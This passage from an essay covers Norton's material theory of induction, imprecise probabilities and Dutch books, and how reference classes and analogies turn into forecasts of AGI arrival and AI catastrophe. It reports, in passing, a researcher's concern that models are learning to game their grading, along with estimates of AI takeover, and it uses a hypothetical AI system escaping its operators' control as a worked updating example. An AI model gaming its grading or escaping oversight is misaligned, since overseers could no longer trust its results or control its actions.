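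Repeating this gives what Norton calls completely neutral support. A claim has strength 1 if the background information entails it, 0 if the background information contradicts it, and I otherwise. This breaks the addition rule for probabilities, which would require I + I = I. Only zero satisfies that equation, but if all the possibilities had probability zero, their total could not be 1.

A second argument reaches the same result without splitting possibilities. Suppose that we know so little that every claim has as much support as its denial. Suppose also that a claim never has more support than something it entails. Take three possibilities, A1, A2 and A3, exactly one of which is true. A1 entails "A1 or A3", which is the denial of A2 and so has the same support as A2. Therefore A1 has no more support than A2. The same reasoning applies to any two of the possibilities, in either order, so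 all three have equal support.

Both arguments depend on complete ignorance. Someone who knows that people usually add only a little water to their wine has a reason to favour some mixtures, so neutral support no longer applies. A Bayesian may deny that anyone is ever that ignorant. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, had already argued that complete ignorance is possible and that no probability distribution represents it.

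### Can a person learn from neutral support?

Neutral support prevents the two mistakes Norton describes. A broad claim about the goblet has no more support than a narrow one, so combining possibilities cannot produce near-certainty. Learning that the world has lasted t years rules out every shorter lifetime and leaves the rest with neutral support, I.

*Cosmic Confusions* adds the rule that if two hypotheses have neutral support and both entail the evidence, they still have equal support after we learn it. For the physical constant, this gives k135 and k136 equal support once the evidence has excluded all the other values, which is a better answer than probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

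The same rule allows only limited learning, because evidence can eliminate hypotheses but cannot rank those that remain. Suppose someone has neutral support for every complete record of eleven draws from a bag, and the first ten balls are red. The record that continues with a red ball and the one that continues with a blue ball both entail what the person has seen, so they still have equal support. The person therefore has no more reason to expect red than blue, and the same would be true after ten thousand red balls.

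Norton treats this as a correct description of cases in which no fact connects past draws with future ones. To learn more, the person would have to discover a relevant fact, such as that all the balls in the bag came from one batch. Norton concedes that nobody yet has a complete logic that covers both neutral evidence and evidence that favours one side, so there is no general account of how support stops being neutral. For the two coins, neutral support would mean that "A lands heads" has strength I however often B has landed heads, unless some fact links the coins.

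### A range of probabilities in place of one

Many Bayesians accept that a single probability is a poor way to express ignorance and use several instead. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin 2014) illustrates the problem with two claims that have tiny probabilities. One is that *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words, and the other is that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. It would be astonishing to learn that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay, but the word count would surprise nobody, since the play must have some number of words. A single low probability does not distinguish the two cases.

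An imprecise probability represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Benétreau-Dupin, following the philosopher James Joyce, compares the set to a committee. Each member has ordinary probabilities and updates them by Bayes' theorem, and the person believes only what all the members agree on. If the members disagree about whether a claim is more probable than its denial, the person takes no position.

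The coins show how this works for an analogy. Suppose ρ is 0.1 for one member, 0.9 for another, and somewhere in between for the rest. As before, all biases are equally likely at the start. The table shows the range of the members' probabilities after different results.

| Results so far | Probability that the coins are alike | Probability that A lands heads next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.50 |
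| B: 9 heads in 10 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.80 |
| B: 900 heads in 1,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.54 to 0.86 |
| B: 9 in 10; A: 9 in 10 | 0.25 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| B: 9 in 10; A: 1 in 10 | 0.0003 to 0.03 | 0.17 to 0.18 |

Before any tosses, the members agree about A, but only because none of them has any information about it. Evidence about the source, B, makes them disagree, and a longer record of B slightly increases the disagreement. Ten tosses of the target, A, nearly end the disagreement, even when A also lands heads 9 times in 10 and the members still differ widely about whether the coins are alike, because by then the tosses of A matter more than the analogy. Using only ρ = 0.5 would have given 0.67 in the second row and hidden how much that figure depended on the choice of ρ.

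Someone who uses a range of probabilities must still choose its width. If the range comes from every possible probability function, as complete ignorance would seem to require, it stays at 0 to 1 for an uncertain claim, because some of the functions are so extreme that no realistic amount of evidence moves them. Statisticians who use the method therefore settle for near-ignorance and leave out the most extreme priors. Norton can ask for a fact that supports their choice of which priors to leave out. For example, a range for ρ of 0.1 to 0.9 needs a reason why it does not begin at 0.05.

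Norton mainly objects that these sets use probabilities to imitate a logic that isn't probabilistic. A defender who replaces one probability function with many has given up the claim that strengths of support add up, so it would be simpler to write down the other logic directly. Norton also argues that no set of probability functions treats claims and their denials alike. Every probability function rises from 0 for a contradiction to 1 for a necessary truth, and exchanging each claim with its denial reverses that order. Benétreau-Dupin answers that it is enough if, for every function that gives a claim some probability, the set contains another that gives the claim's denial the same probability. The set then gives any single uncertain claim the same range of probabilities as its denial, although Norton is right that the functions are no longer probability functions after the exchange.

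The practical disagreement is smaller than this suggests. Walley's version gives every claim about which we know nothing a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. *Why Not Bayes* accepts that this pair serves the same purpose as the value I. Norton also accepts sets of probabilities where the facts are too weak to fix a single probability but still support some probabilities.

### Do choices require numbers?

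Defenders of probability often argue that people who have to make decisions need it. Their best-known argument uses the Dutch book, a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens, like the pair that cost $105 and returned $100. A person is open to a Dutch book exactly when their betting prices break the rules of probability.

Norton applies the argument to neutral support. Suppose a person's evidence supports each of the three possible mixtures in the goblet as much as its denial. If this person thinks any bet on a mixture is fair, it must be a bet at even odds, such as winning $1 if the goblet holds that mixture and losing $1 if it doesn't. Someone who takes that bet on all three mixtures wins once and loses twice, so they are sure to lose $1 overall. Norton concludes that such a person should not take these bets. Declining is reasonable for someone who has no idea what is in the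 goblet, and the certain loss doesn't show that they have misjudged the evidence.

The loss also depends on who offers the bets. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that a friendly bookmaker could use the same inconsistent prices to guarantee the bettor a gain. Someone who would buy the two bets for $105 should also be willing to sell them for $105, and would then pay out only $100.

Like Howson's proof about fair bets, the Dutch book argument assumes that every claim has a fair price at which the person would take either side of a bet. Norton argues that this assumption already contains the rules of probability. Suppose someone bets on many similar claims at price q, each bet pays 1 if its claim is true, and a share p of the claims is true. The average gain per bet is p − q for a buyer and q − p for a seller, so the two sides are equally attractive only if q equals p. Fair prices are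 therefore frequencies, which obey the rules of probability.

The assumption roughly holds for insurers, casinos and futures traders, who have to name prices, and Norton agrees that they should reason with probabilities. Even they leave a gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. Walley's theory allows for this gap. Someone whose range for A is 0.53 to 0.80 would pay up to 53 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if A lands heads, and would sell the bet for 80 cents or more. They would do neither at prices in between, and nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

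A Bayesian can reply that people sometimes have to choose. A doctor must either give a patient an untested drug or withhold it, and both have consequences. But ignorance makes the usual shortcuts, such as giving every state the same probability, unreliable. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) considers two options whose values depend on which of two states is the actual one. Option 1 is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and option 2 is worth 1 and 7. If both states have a probability of 1/2, option 1 has an expected value of 5 and option 2 has 4. If the second state is divided into two duplicates and all three states have a probability of 1/3, option 1 has an expected value of 4 and option 2 has 5, so the recommendation changes even though the options are the same.

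A person's choice alone does not reveal a probability, much less show that the evidence supports one, even though some probability will fit whatever they choose. Option 1 has the higher expected value if the probability of the first state is above 5/12. But someone might choose option 1 simply because its worst result is 2, while the worst result of option 2 is 1.

Ranges of probabilities do not determine every choice either. If the bet on A costs 60 cents, the expected result ranges from a loss of 7 cents to a profit of 20. Benétreau-Dupin lists several rules for such cases. A cautious rule, which compares options by their lowest expected value, rejects the bet, and a bold one, which uses the highest, accepts it. A rule that requires all the members of the committee to agree recommends neither accepting nor rejecting it. At 50 cents every member would buy the bet, and at 85 cents none would,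 so the range can decide some cases without a precise probability.

Norton's neutral support does not help the doctor choose, because "the drug works" and "the drug does not work" both have strength I. Someone who accepts his account of the evidence still needs a separate rule for choosing.

### A regularity that no known fact explains

Norton's restraint can also seem excessive. In 2015 the philosopher Richard Dawid argued that the material theory rejects an inference that most people would find obviously good. The objection uses a dome that Norton had invented for another purpose. A tiny mass rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome, whose surface falls by (2/3g) r^(3/2) at a distance r from the top, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. In suitable units, Newton's laws then give

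d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is r = 0 at all times, so the mass never moves. Another, for any time T, is r = 0 until T and r = (t − T)⁴/144 from then on. The mass may therefore start to slide at any moment and in any direction without a push. The laws allow all these possibilities and assign none of them a probability, which is why Norton regards the dome as a physical case of neutral support.

Suppose that people could run the experiment, and that the mass slid off after exactly 16.8 seconds every time. Dawid imagined a hundred trials. Peden (2021), in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, raises the number to 20,000 and objects that Norton's theory does not allow us to predict that the next trial will also take 16.8 seconds, although this prediction seems plainly reasonable. The theory requires a fact to license the prediction, and the physics of the dome supplies none.

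Norton gives two answers, depending on what the observers believe. If they doubt that Newton's laws are complete, their prediction depends on what further physics they suspect. If they remain certain that the laws are complete, the regularity is a coincidence and they should have no expectation about the next trial. Norton compares them to a gambler who sees a fair roulette wheel land on black twenty times in a row and should not expect black again.

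Peden finds both answers inadequate. The results do not count against the physics of the dome, because that physics never made a regular pattern less likely than an irregular one. The comparison with roulette also fails, because the gambler knows that the spins are independent and that each has a fixed chance of black, while nobody knows anything similar about the dome.

Peden instead defends the theory by finding a fact that Dawid had overlooked. Within any finite collection of trials, more than 99 per cent of the possible groups of 20,000 trials have a share ending at 16.8 seconds that is within one percentage point of the share in the whole collection. This is a theorem about counting, and it holds however large the finite collection is. If the observed trials are one of these representative groups, at least 99 per cent of all trials end at 16.8 seconds, and the next very probably will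 too. Peden counts it as a local fact that there are finitely many trials of the dome and at least 20,000 of them. The defence needs large samples, because groups of only a hundred trials, as in Dawid's case, do not typically come within one percentage point of the whole. If the true share were a half and the collection very large, only about a quarter of such groups would come that close, although about 96 per cent would come within ten points.

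The weak step is from "most groups are representative" to "this group probably is". It would be safe if somebody had chosen the 20,000 trials at random from the whole collection, but they are just the first 20,000. Peden holds that Norton's theory does not require proof of random selection and that the inference stands unless there is evidence of bias. On similar terms, Norton allows an inference from a few samples of bismuth to the melting point of all bismuth. A Bayesian would point out that the step treats every group as equally likely to be the observed one, and that other priors would block it.

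Peden's defence also conflicts with what Norton says about the dome. Norton's rule for neutral support gives equal support to records that continue the pattern and records that break it, after any number of trials, just as with the balls in the bag. If Peden is right, the observers should expect the pattern to continue, even if they remain certain of the physics. The defence answers Dawid's objection to the material theory only by allowing an inference that Norton rejects.

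However, counting groups only connects a sample with the larger collection that contains it, so it does not help with analogies. Trials of platinum are not a sample of trials of rhodium, and one coin's tosses are not a sample of another's.

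## How have analogies been turned into probabilities for AI outcomes?

AI forecasters have no sample to generalise from, because the events that interest them most have never happened. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson of the foundation Open Philanthropy tried to estimate when someone would first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. He took his starting probability from comparisons with other ambitious projects and set out the steps from those comparisons to his result.

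The report describes an imaginary person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that most people treat as the start of the field. Once a year this person hears how much labour and computing power has gone into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. The report's question is what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

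### Sixty-four years without success

One method uses Laplace's rule of succession, the Johnson-Carnap rule with two outcomes and both α's equal to 1. If each year of research counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the rule gives a probability of success of 1/66 in the next year and 20 per cent within the next 16 years.

Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, gives AGI a probability of 1/2 in the first year of research and 10/11 in the first ten years. The results also depend on the length of a trial. The ten-year probability is 5/6 with two-year trials and 120/121 with monthly trials. The principle of indifference has a similar problem, because its probabilities depend on how the possibilities are listed.

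The remedy is to choose a lower chance of success on the first trial. Call it 1/m. The α for success stays at 1, and the α for failure becomes m − 1. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(m + n), and the chance that the next T trials all fail is

(m + n − 1)/(m + n) × (m + n)/(m + n + 1) × … × (m + n + T − 2)/(m + n + T − 1)

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (m + n − 1)/(m + n + T − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

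T / (m + n + T − 1)

With n = 64 and T = 16, setting m to 100 gives 8.9 per cent, 300 gives 4.2 per cent and 1,000 gives 1.5 per cent. The research record is the same in all three cases, so the sixfold difference comes entirely from the choice of m.

The record of failure changes the probabilities less than one might expect. An m of 300 amounts to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures, compared with 64 real failures. Without the real failures, the three probabilities would be 13.9, 5.1 and 1.6 per cent. For someone who starts at 1/1,000, the 64 years of failure lower the probability from 1.6 to 1.5 per cent.

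### How a comparison becomes a value for m

Davidson chose m using reference classes. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one, so the frequency of a result among them can serve as a first estimate. The table shows the four classes, the first-trial chance he drew from each, and the probability of AGI by 2036 that the formula gives.

| Comparison class | First-trial chance | AGI by 2036 | How informative he thought it |
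|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 4.2% or 12% | Most |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 8.9% | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

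In the first class he listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Under the rule, the chance of success reaches one half after m − 1 trials, so this median would give an m of 76 and a probability of about 10 per cent by 2036. He did not use these figures, because the list contains only fields that succeeded. He conservatively judged that a field in this class has a 25 per cent chance of success within 100 years. Setting 100/(m + 99) equal to 0.25 gives an m of about 300. The 25 per cent is a judgement, and somebody else could choose 15 or 40 from the same 11 cases.

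He used the second class to check the method. Scientific fields were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he put the expected number arriving within a decade below 0.5. A first-trial probability that implied many more arrivals would be too high. For the third class, he assumed that history contains two transformative developments and gave more weight to years with faster technological progress. He reasoned that AGI cannot be more likely than a transformative development of any kind. The conjectures come from the research group AI Impacts, which found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

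The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson trusted them least because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The class he thought most similar has few examples, and the list has a known bias. Someone comparing a new pair of coins with earlier pairs faces the same tradeoff, because pairs from the same mint, year and machine are more similar but there are fewer of them. The classes also give conflicting estimates, since the optimistic 1/50 from one is above the upper limits from two of the others.

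He did not use a formula to combine them. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as a single figure, and wrote that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. In Open Philanthropy's published summary, he explained that he used several classes to reduce the problem of choosing one. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* identifies the first-trial chance, and the subjective selection of classes behind it, as what the method depends on most.

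His framework also has a setting for how much to trust the comparison. Multiplying both α's by the same number v leaves the first-trial chance unchanged, but a larger v makes it more resistant to evidence. v should be large if AGI closely resembles the members of a single class that are all about equally hard to build, and small if the resemblances are loose. Starting from 1/100, fifty failures lower the annual chance to 1/105 if v is 10, to 1/150 if v is 1 and to 1/600 if v is 0.1. He preferred values between 0.5 and 1, which give a chance of 6.4 and 8.9 per cent by 2036. A low ρ, the probability that two coins are alike, moves the prediction back towards what one would have thought without the source, whereas a low v keeps the same starting point but lets evidence change the prediction faster.

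In principle, the research record can also help to choose between comparisons. Suppose we give equal weight to first-trial chances of 1/100 and 1/1,000. The probability of 64 failures in a row is 99/163, or 0.61, under the first and 999/1,063, or 0.94, under the second. Observing those failures moves the weights only to 39 and 61 per cent, and the weighted average probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.4 per cent. Failure was likely under both, so observing it does little to show which comparison is better.

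### From 4 per cent to 8

The headline figure is 8 per cent, about twice what the central first-trial chance gives when each trial is a calendar year. It is higher because Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total labour that has gone into AI research, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. He expected both to grow fast until 2036, so the coming 16 years would contain more trials than 16 ordinary years. If they count as 32 ordinary years, for example, the formula gives 32/(300 + 64 + 31), or 8.1 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for 16 years.

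His central estimates were 4 per cent for calendar years, 8 per cent for labour and 15 per cent for computing power. He gave each of these a weight of 30 per cent and gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and he said that he set these weights by intuition. A simple weighted average comes to about 8 per cent, and his fuller calculation, which updates the weights on the failures so far, gives nearly the same result. The result is 1 per cent under a combination of cautious choices and 18 per cent under a combination of bold ones.

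The starting date also involves a comparison. The bold version gives most weight to a start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to that of a human brain became affordable, on the assumption that earlier failures are weak evidence about later chances. With a first-trial chance of 1/100, the later date raises the probability of success by 2036 from 8.9 to 12 per cent. With a chance of 1/1,000, it makes no visible difference.

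### The human brain as the source

Other forecasters made the brain their main comparison. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, traces the method to 1970, when the statistician I. J. Good started from an estimate that the brain has about 10^12 neurons. Good assumed that components would keep shrinking at the usual rate, and projected a machine as capable as a person in 1993, give or take ten years. According to the same paper, Ajeya Cotra's much more detailed forecast of 2020 has a median date of 2052 for transformative AI and a 15 per cent probability by 2036.

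These forecasts use the brain to estimate how much computation is enough, and the trend in the price of computation to turn that amount into a date. The forecaster has to assume that a machine with about as much computation as a brain could do about as much as a person. Davidson's method instead uses the comparison with other projects to estimate how hard the task is, and it doesn't treat any particular amount of computation as enough.

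*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, values the second approach mainly as a check on forecasts built on technical trends, which may all share the same errors. It gives less weight to the particular numbers the approach produces. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economic study, uses similar mathematics without the comparisons. It treats each month as a trial with an unknown chance of success and requires several breakthroughs, the number of which is also uncertain. But it takes people's beliefs about the date of transformative AI as given, because it studies how those beliefs affect household saving.

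### What the method left out

Davidson deliberately excluded most evidence about AI itself, including what the best systems could already do, how fast they were improving and which problems remained. He offered the result as a prior for people to update on that evidence, which he noted some would regard as the most important. He also showed how using a small part of it would change the estimate. Anyone who thought in 2021 that AGI was impossible before the end of 2025 could add five more failures to the record, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent.

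If nobody builds AGI in 2026 either, n is 70 and T is 10 in the calendar-year formula. The probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 5.6 per cent if m is 100, 2.6 per cent if m is 300 and 0.9 per cent if m is 1,000.

Forecasts from inside the laboratories are far higher. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg gives that probability for 2028 and defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, three to six years later. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at a provisional 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala,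 2026). Part of the gap arises because minimal AGI is an easier target than Davidson's AGI, but Legg and Hassabis can also use all the evidence that Davidson set aside.

With an m of 300, the odds against AGI by 2036 are about 37 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence from recent AI progress would have to be 37 times as probable if AGI is coming by then as if it is not to raise the probability to one half. The factor is 17 with an m of 100 and 107 with an m of 1,000. People who disagree about the comparison class can therefore differ sixfold on how strong that evidence must be.

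### Extinct animals and past disasters

For AI catastrophes, the record is even less helpful than for AGI, because there is no list of attempts. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, looked for substitutes. One reference class compares superhuman AI to the arrival of a new and more capable species. It includes the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached their territory, projections of how many mammal species human activity will eventually drive extinct, and the effects of invasive mammals. Some figures include an adjustment for humans being an exceptional species.

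The share of species that died out serves as an estimate of the probability that humanity will. This treats humanity as one more species, with no special reason to expect it to survive or die out. Freitas Groff weighted each class, lowering some weights by intuition, and combined the estimates with a weighted geometric mean. A zero in any class would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced every 0 or 1 with the next most extreme value.

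The choice of weights can change the result considerably. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the species class suggests a probability of 0.3 and another class suggests 0.001. With equal weights, the geometric mean is √(0.3 × 0.001), or about 0.017. Giving the species class a weight of 0.7 gives 0.054, about three times as high. An ordinary average with equal weights would be 0.15.

In the comments on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a forum post that presents the work, a reader argued that people facing AI are less like mammoths facing human hunters than like the other kinds of human alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared, because those competed with the newcomers for the same resources. Freitas Groff largely agreed. He found it very unclear how often such groups had died out, thought the rate was probably about the same as for species in general, and gave the species class more weight. He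 left the probability for that class unchanged, so the analogy affected the result only through the weight.

A simpler method is to count past disasters. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* finds 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. For events that killed 10 per cent, the rate is 0.2 per cent a year. If that rate stayed constant, the probability of at least one such event from 2027 to 2050 would be 1 − 0.998^24, or 4.7 per cent. But 0.2 per cent a year is about one event in five centuries, so counting one more would double it. And since AI caused none of these disasters, using the rate to estimate the risk from AI requires an assumption about how AI resembles their causes.

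### Numbers that rest on something else

It is hard to find explicit reference classes behind the best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe from 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and between May and June 2026 it asked them how likely it is that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median answers for two scenarios, one with slow AI progress until 2030 and one with rapid progress. The table also includes the experts' estimates without either assumption, and the median forecast of four AI models from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

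| AI catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Experts, no assumption | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12.3% |

The experts' reasons concern mechanisms. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10 per cent threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. These reasons explain why the figures should be higher for rapid progress than for slow progress, but not why the figure for 2050 should be 5 per cent rather than 3 or 8.

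The experts also put the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2050 at 4.2 per cent, close to the 4.7 per cent from the historical rate. The two may agree by accident, since a forecaster can reach 4.2 per cent in many ways.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* combines a baseline risk with a mechanism by which language models could raise it. The median estimate among 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3 per cent annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if language models had acquired several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The fivefold increase depends on what the models would enable people to do. The 0.3 per cent baseline is the experts' judgement, and any uncertainty in it carries over to the higher figure.

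The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how each of the four AI models in the last column of the table searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. Their probabilities for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. The institute takes the forecasts seriously because in July 2026 a model matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark of forecasting questions. This reasoning is itself an argument by analogy, from questions whose answers are now known to a question about an event that has no precedent.

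Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent within a year and near 50 per cent within three if the laboratories fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). His stated worry is again a mechanism, that training rewards models for high scores and they are learning to game the grading, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). This makes a takeover easier to imagine but does not by itself produce a figure of 50 per cent.

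Other public estimates are statements of opinion. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10 per cent. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) treats such figures as an easy substitute for thinking through a complicated question. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given a range of 10 to 20 per cent. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as saying that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling."

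Formal models can use numbers of this kind as inputs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies how long an agreement to restrain AI could last. Its baseline uses two probabilities of catastrophe from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: 75 per cent if AI development runs at full speed for 18 months, and about 40 per cent under a regime of outside safety assessments. The paper describes both as judgements from a worked example, not estimates of the risk, and repeats the calculation with 25 per cent in place of 75.

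## Are probabilities for AI outcomes warranted when they rest on analogies?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They say a probability needs justification. If two people announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence. A government that restricts people's freedom also has to explain why, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster could justify a probability used to support such a policy.

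A forecaster can generalise from past cases, as an insurer does from the accidents of similar drivers. There is never one correct set of past cases, or reference class, and the choice matters more when the cases are less like the new one. It makes little difference for a coin toss, but might change an estimate for car accidents by 20 per cent. For Greece leaving the euro, a forecaster could use failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a matter of degree, but they think extinction from AI is so unlike past cases that those cases give no basis for a number. Extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents do not show whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

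A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The calculation works because the system is purely physical. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, whose course depends on technical progress and what governments do.

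Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read off the graph of the results.

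### Where the argument agrees with Norton

Norton could accept much of this. Facts about impacts warrant the asteroid estimate, and the complaint that experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers" is close to his warning about manufactured precision. Narayanan and Kapoor also come close to his idea of a fact of analogy when they write that a forecast's accuracy depends on how similar the process behind the event is to the one behind the past cases.

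Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Norton about what makes a probability acceptable. For Norton, a fact can warrant an inference even if nobody knows the fact. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether a policymaker can justify a decision to the people it will burden, so a probability with an unknown warrant would not meet their standard. They claim that these particular forecasts lack justification, but they accept that this could change, and they do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events.

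The two positions also lead to different conclusions about ignorance. On Norton's account, if no fact bears on a claim, its support is neutral and favours it no more and no less than its denial. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates. They reject restrictions on AI development and recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". A reader asked in the comments whether the uncertainty also means the risk could be high, in which case the policies should help then too. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a footnote, saying that those who want to restrict people's freedom carry the burden of proof, so overestimates deserve more scrutiny than underestimates. That is a reasonable rule about who has to argue first, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

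### Rival analogies in 2025

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast reply to the essay, accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology. The charge is unfair, since they accept that people can have probabilities for unique events. A stronger objection is that they dismiss comparisons with extinct species as uninformative, but their own later view of AI also relies on a comparison.

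They set out that view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It treats AI as a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as a separate species or a superintelligent agent. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and explains why they find it hard to reach a middle ground with *AI 2027*. That scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and soon reaching superintelligence.

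The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims made in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to its progress, and that one can set "speculative" risks apart and give them less priority.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't derive a probability from their comparison of AI with electricity, so they can't be accused of false precision. But they conclude from their general view that restricting AI is unnecessary, and Norton would ask what fact makes AI like electricity in the respects that matter for this conclusion. The same question applies to people who compare AI with a new species. Some of the disputed claims, such as those about how fast companies adopt AI, can at least be checked by observation.

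### What numbers are good for

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses the episode to show the harm vague words can do.

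Giving numbers also helps people find out what they disagree about. Suppose one person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, though both might call it "unlikely". Suppose they also agree that an AI system escaping its operators' control for a week would be five times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. After such an escape, the first person would move to 36 per cent and the second to 0.5 per cent. Because they disagree only about the starting point, discussing the escape will not settle their dispute, though it might if they had given it different likelihoods.

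Governments also have to compare risks when they decide how much to spend on each. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that policy decisions rest on beliefs about one-off events, such as whether Iran would comply with the 2015 nuclear agreement, even when no one states those beliefs as numbers.

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the numbers are informative. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not.

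They then rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category and scored it again. With three categories, for example, 60 per cent becomes 50, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If events forecast at 60 per cent happen 60 per cent of the time, rounding worsens their average score from 0.24 to 0.25. The table shows how much rounding worsened the average Brier score.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
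|---|---|---|
| Seven categories in US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three equal categories | 12% | 236% |
| Two equal categories | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original errors were very small. Their median losses were lower, at 55 per cent for three categories and 142 per cent for two, but still substantial. The result counts against John Stuart Mill's view that probability estimates have no real value unless they come from a large body of reliable data, but not against Norton's view, since the forecasters may have responded to relevant facts they could not have listed.

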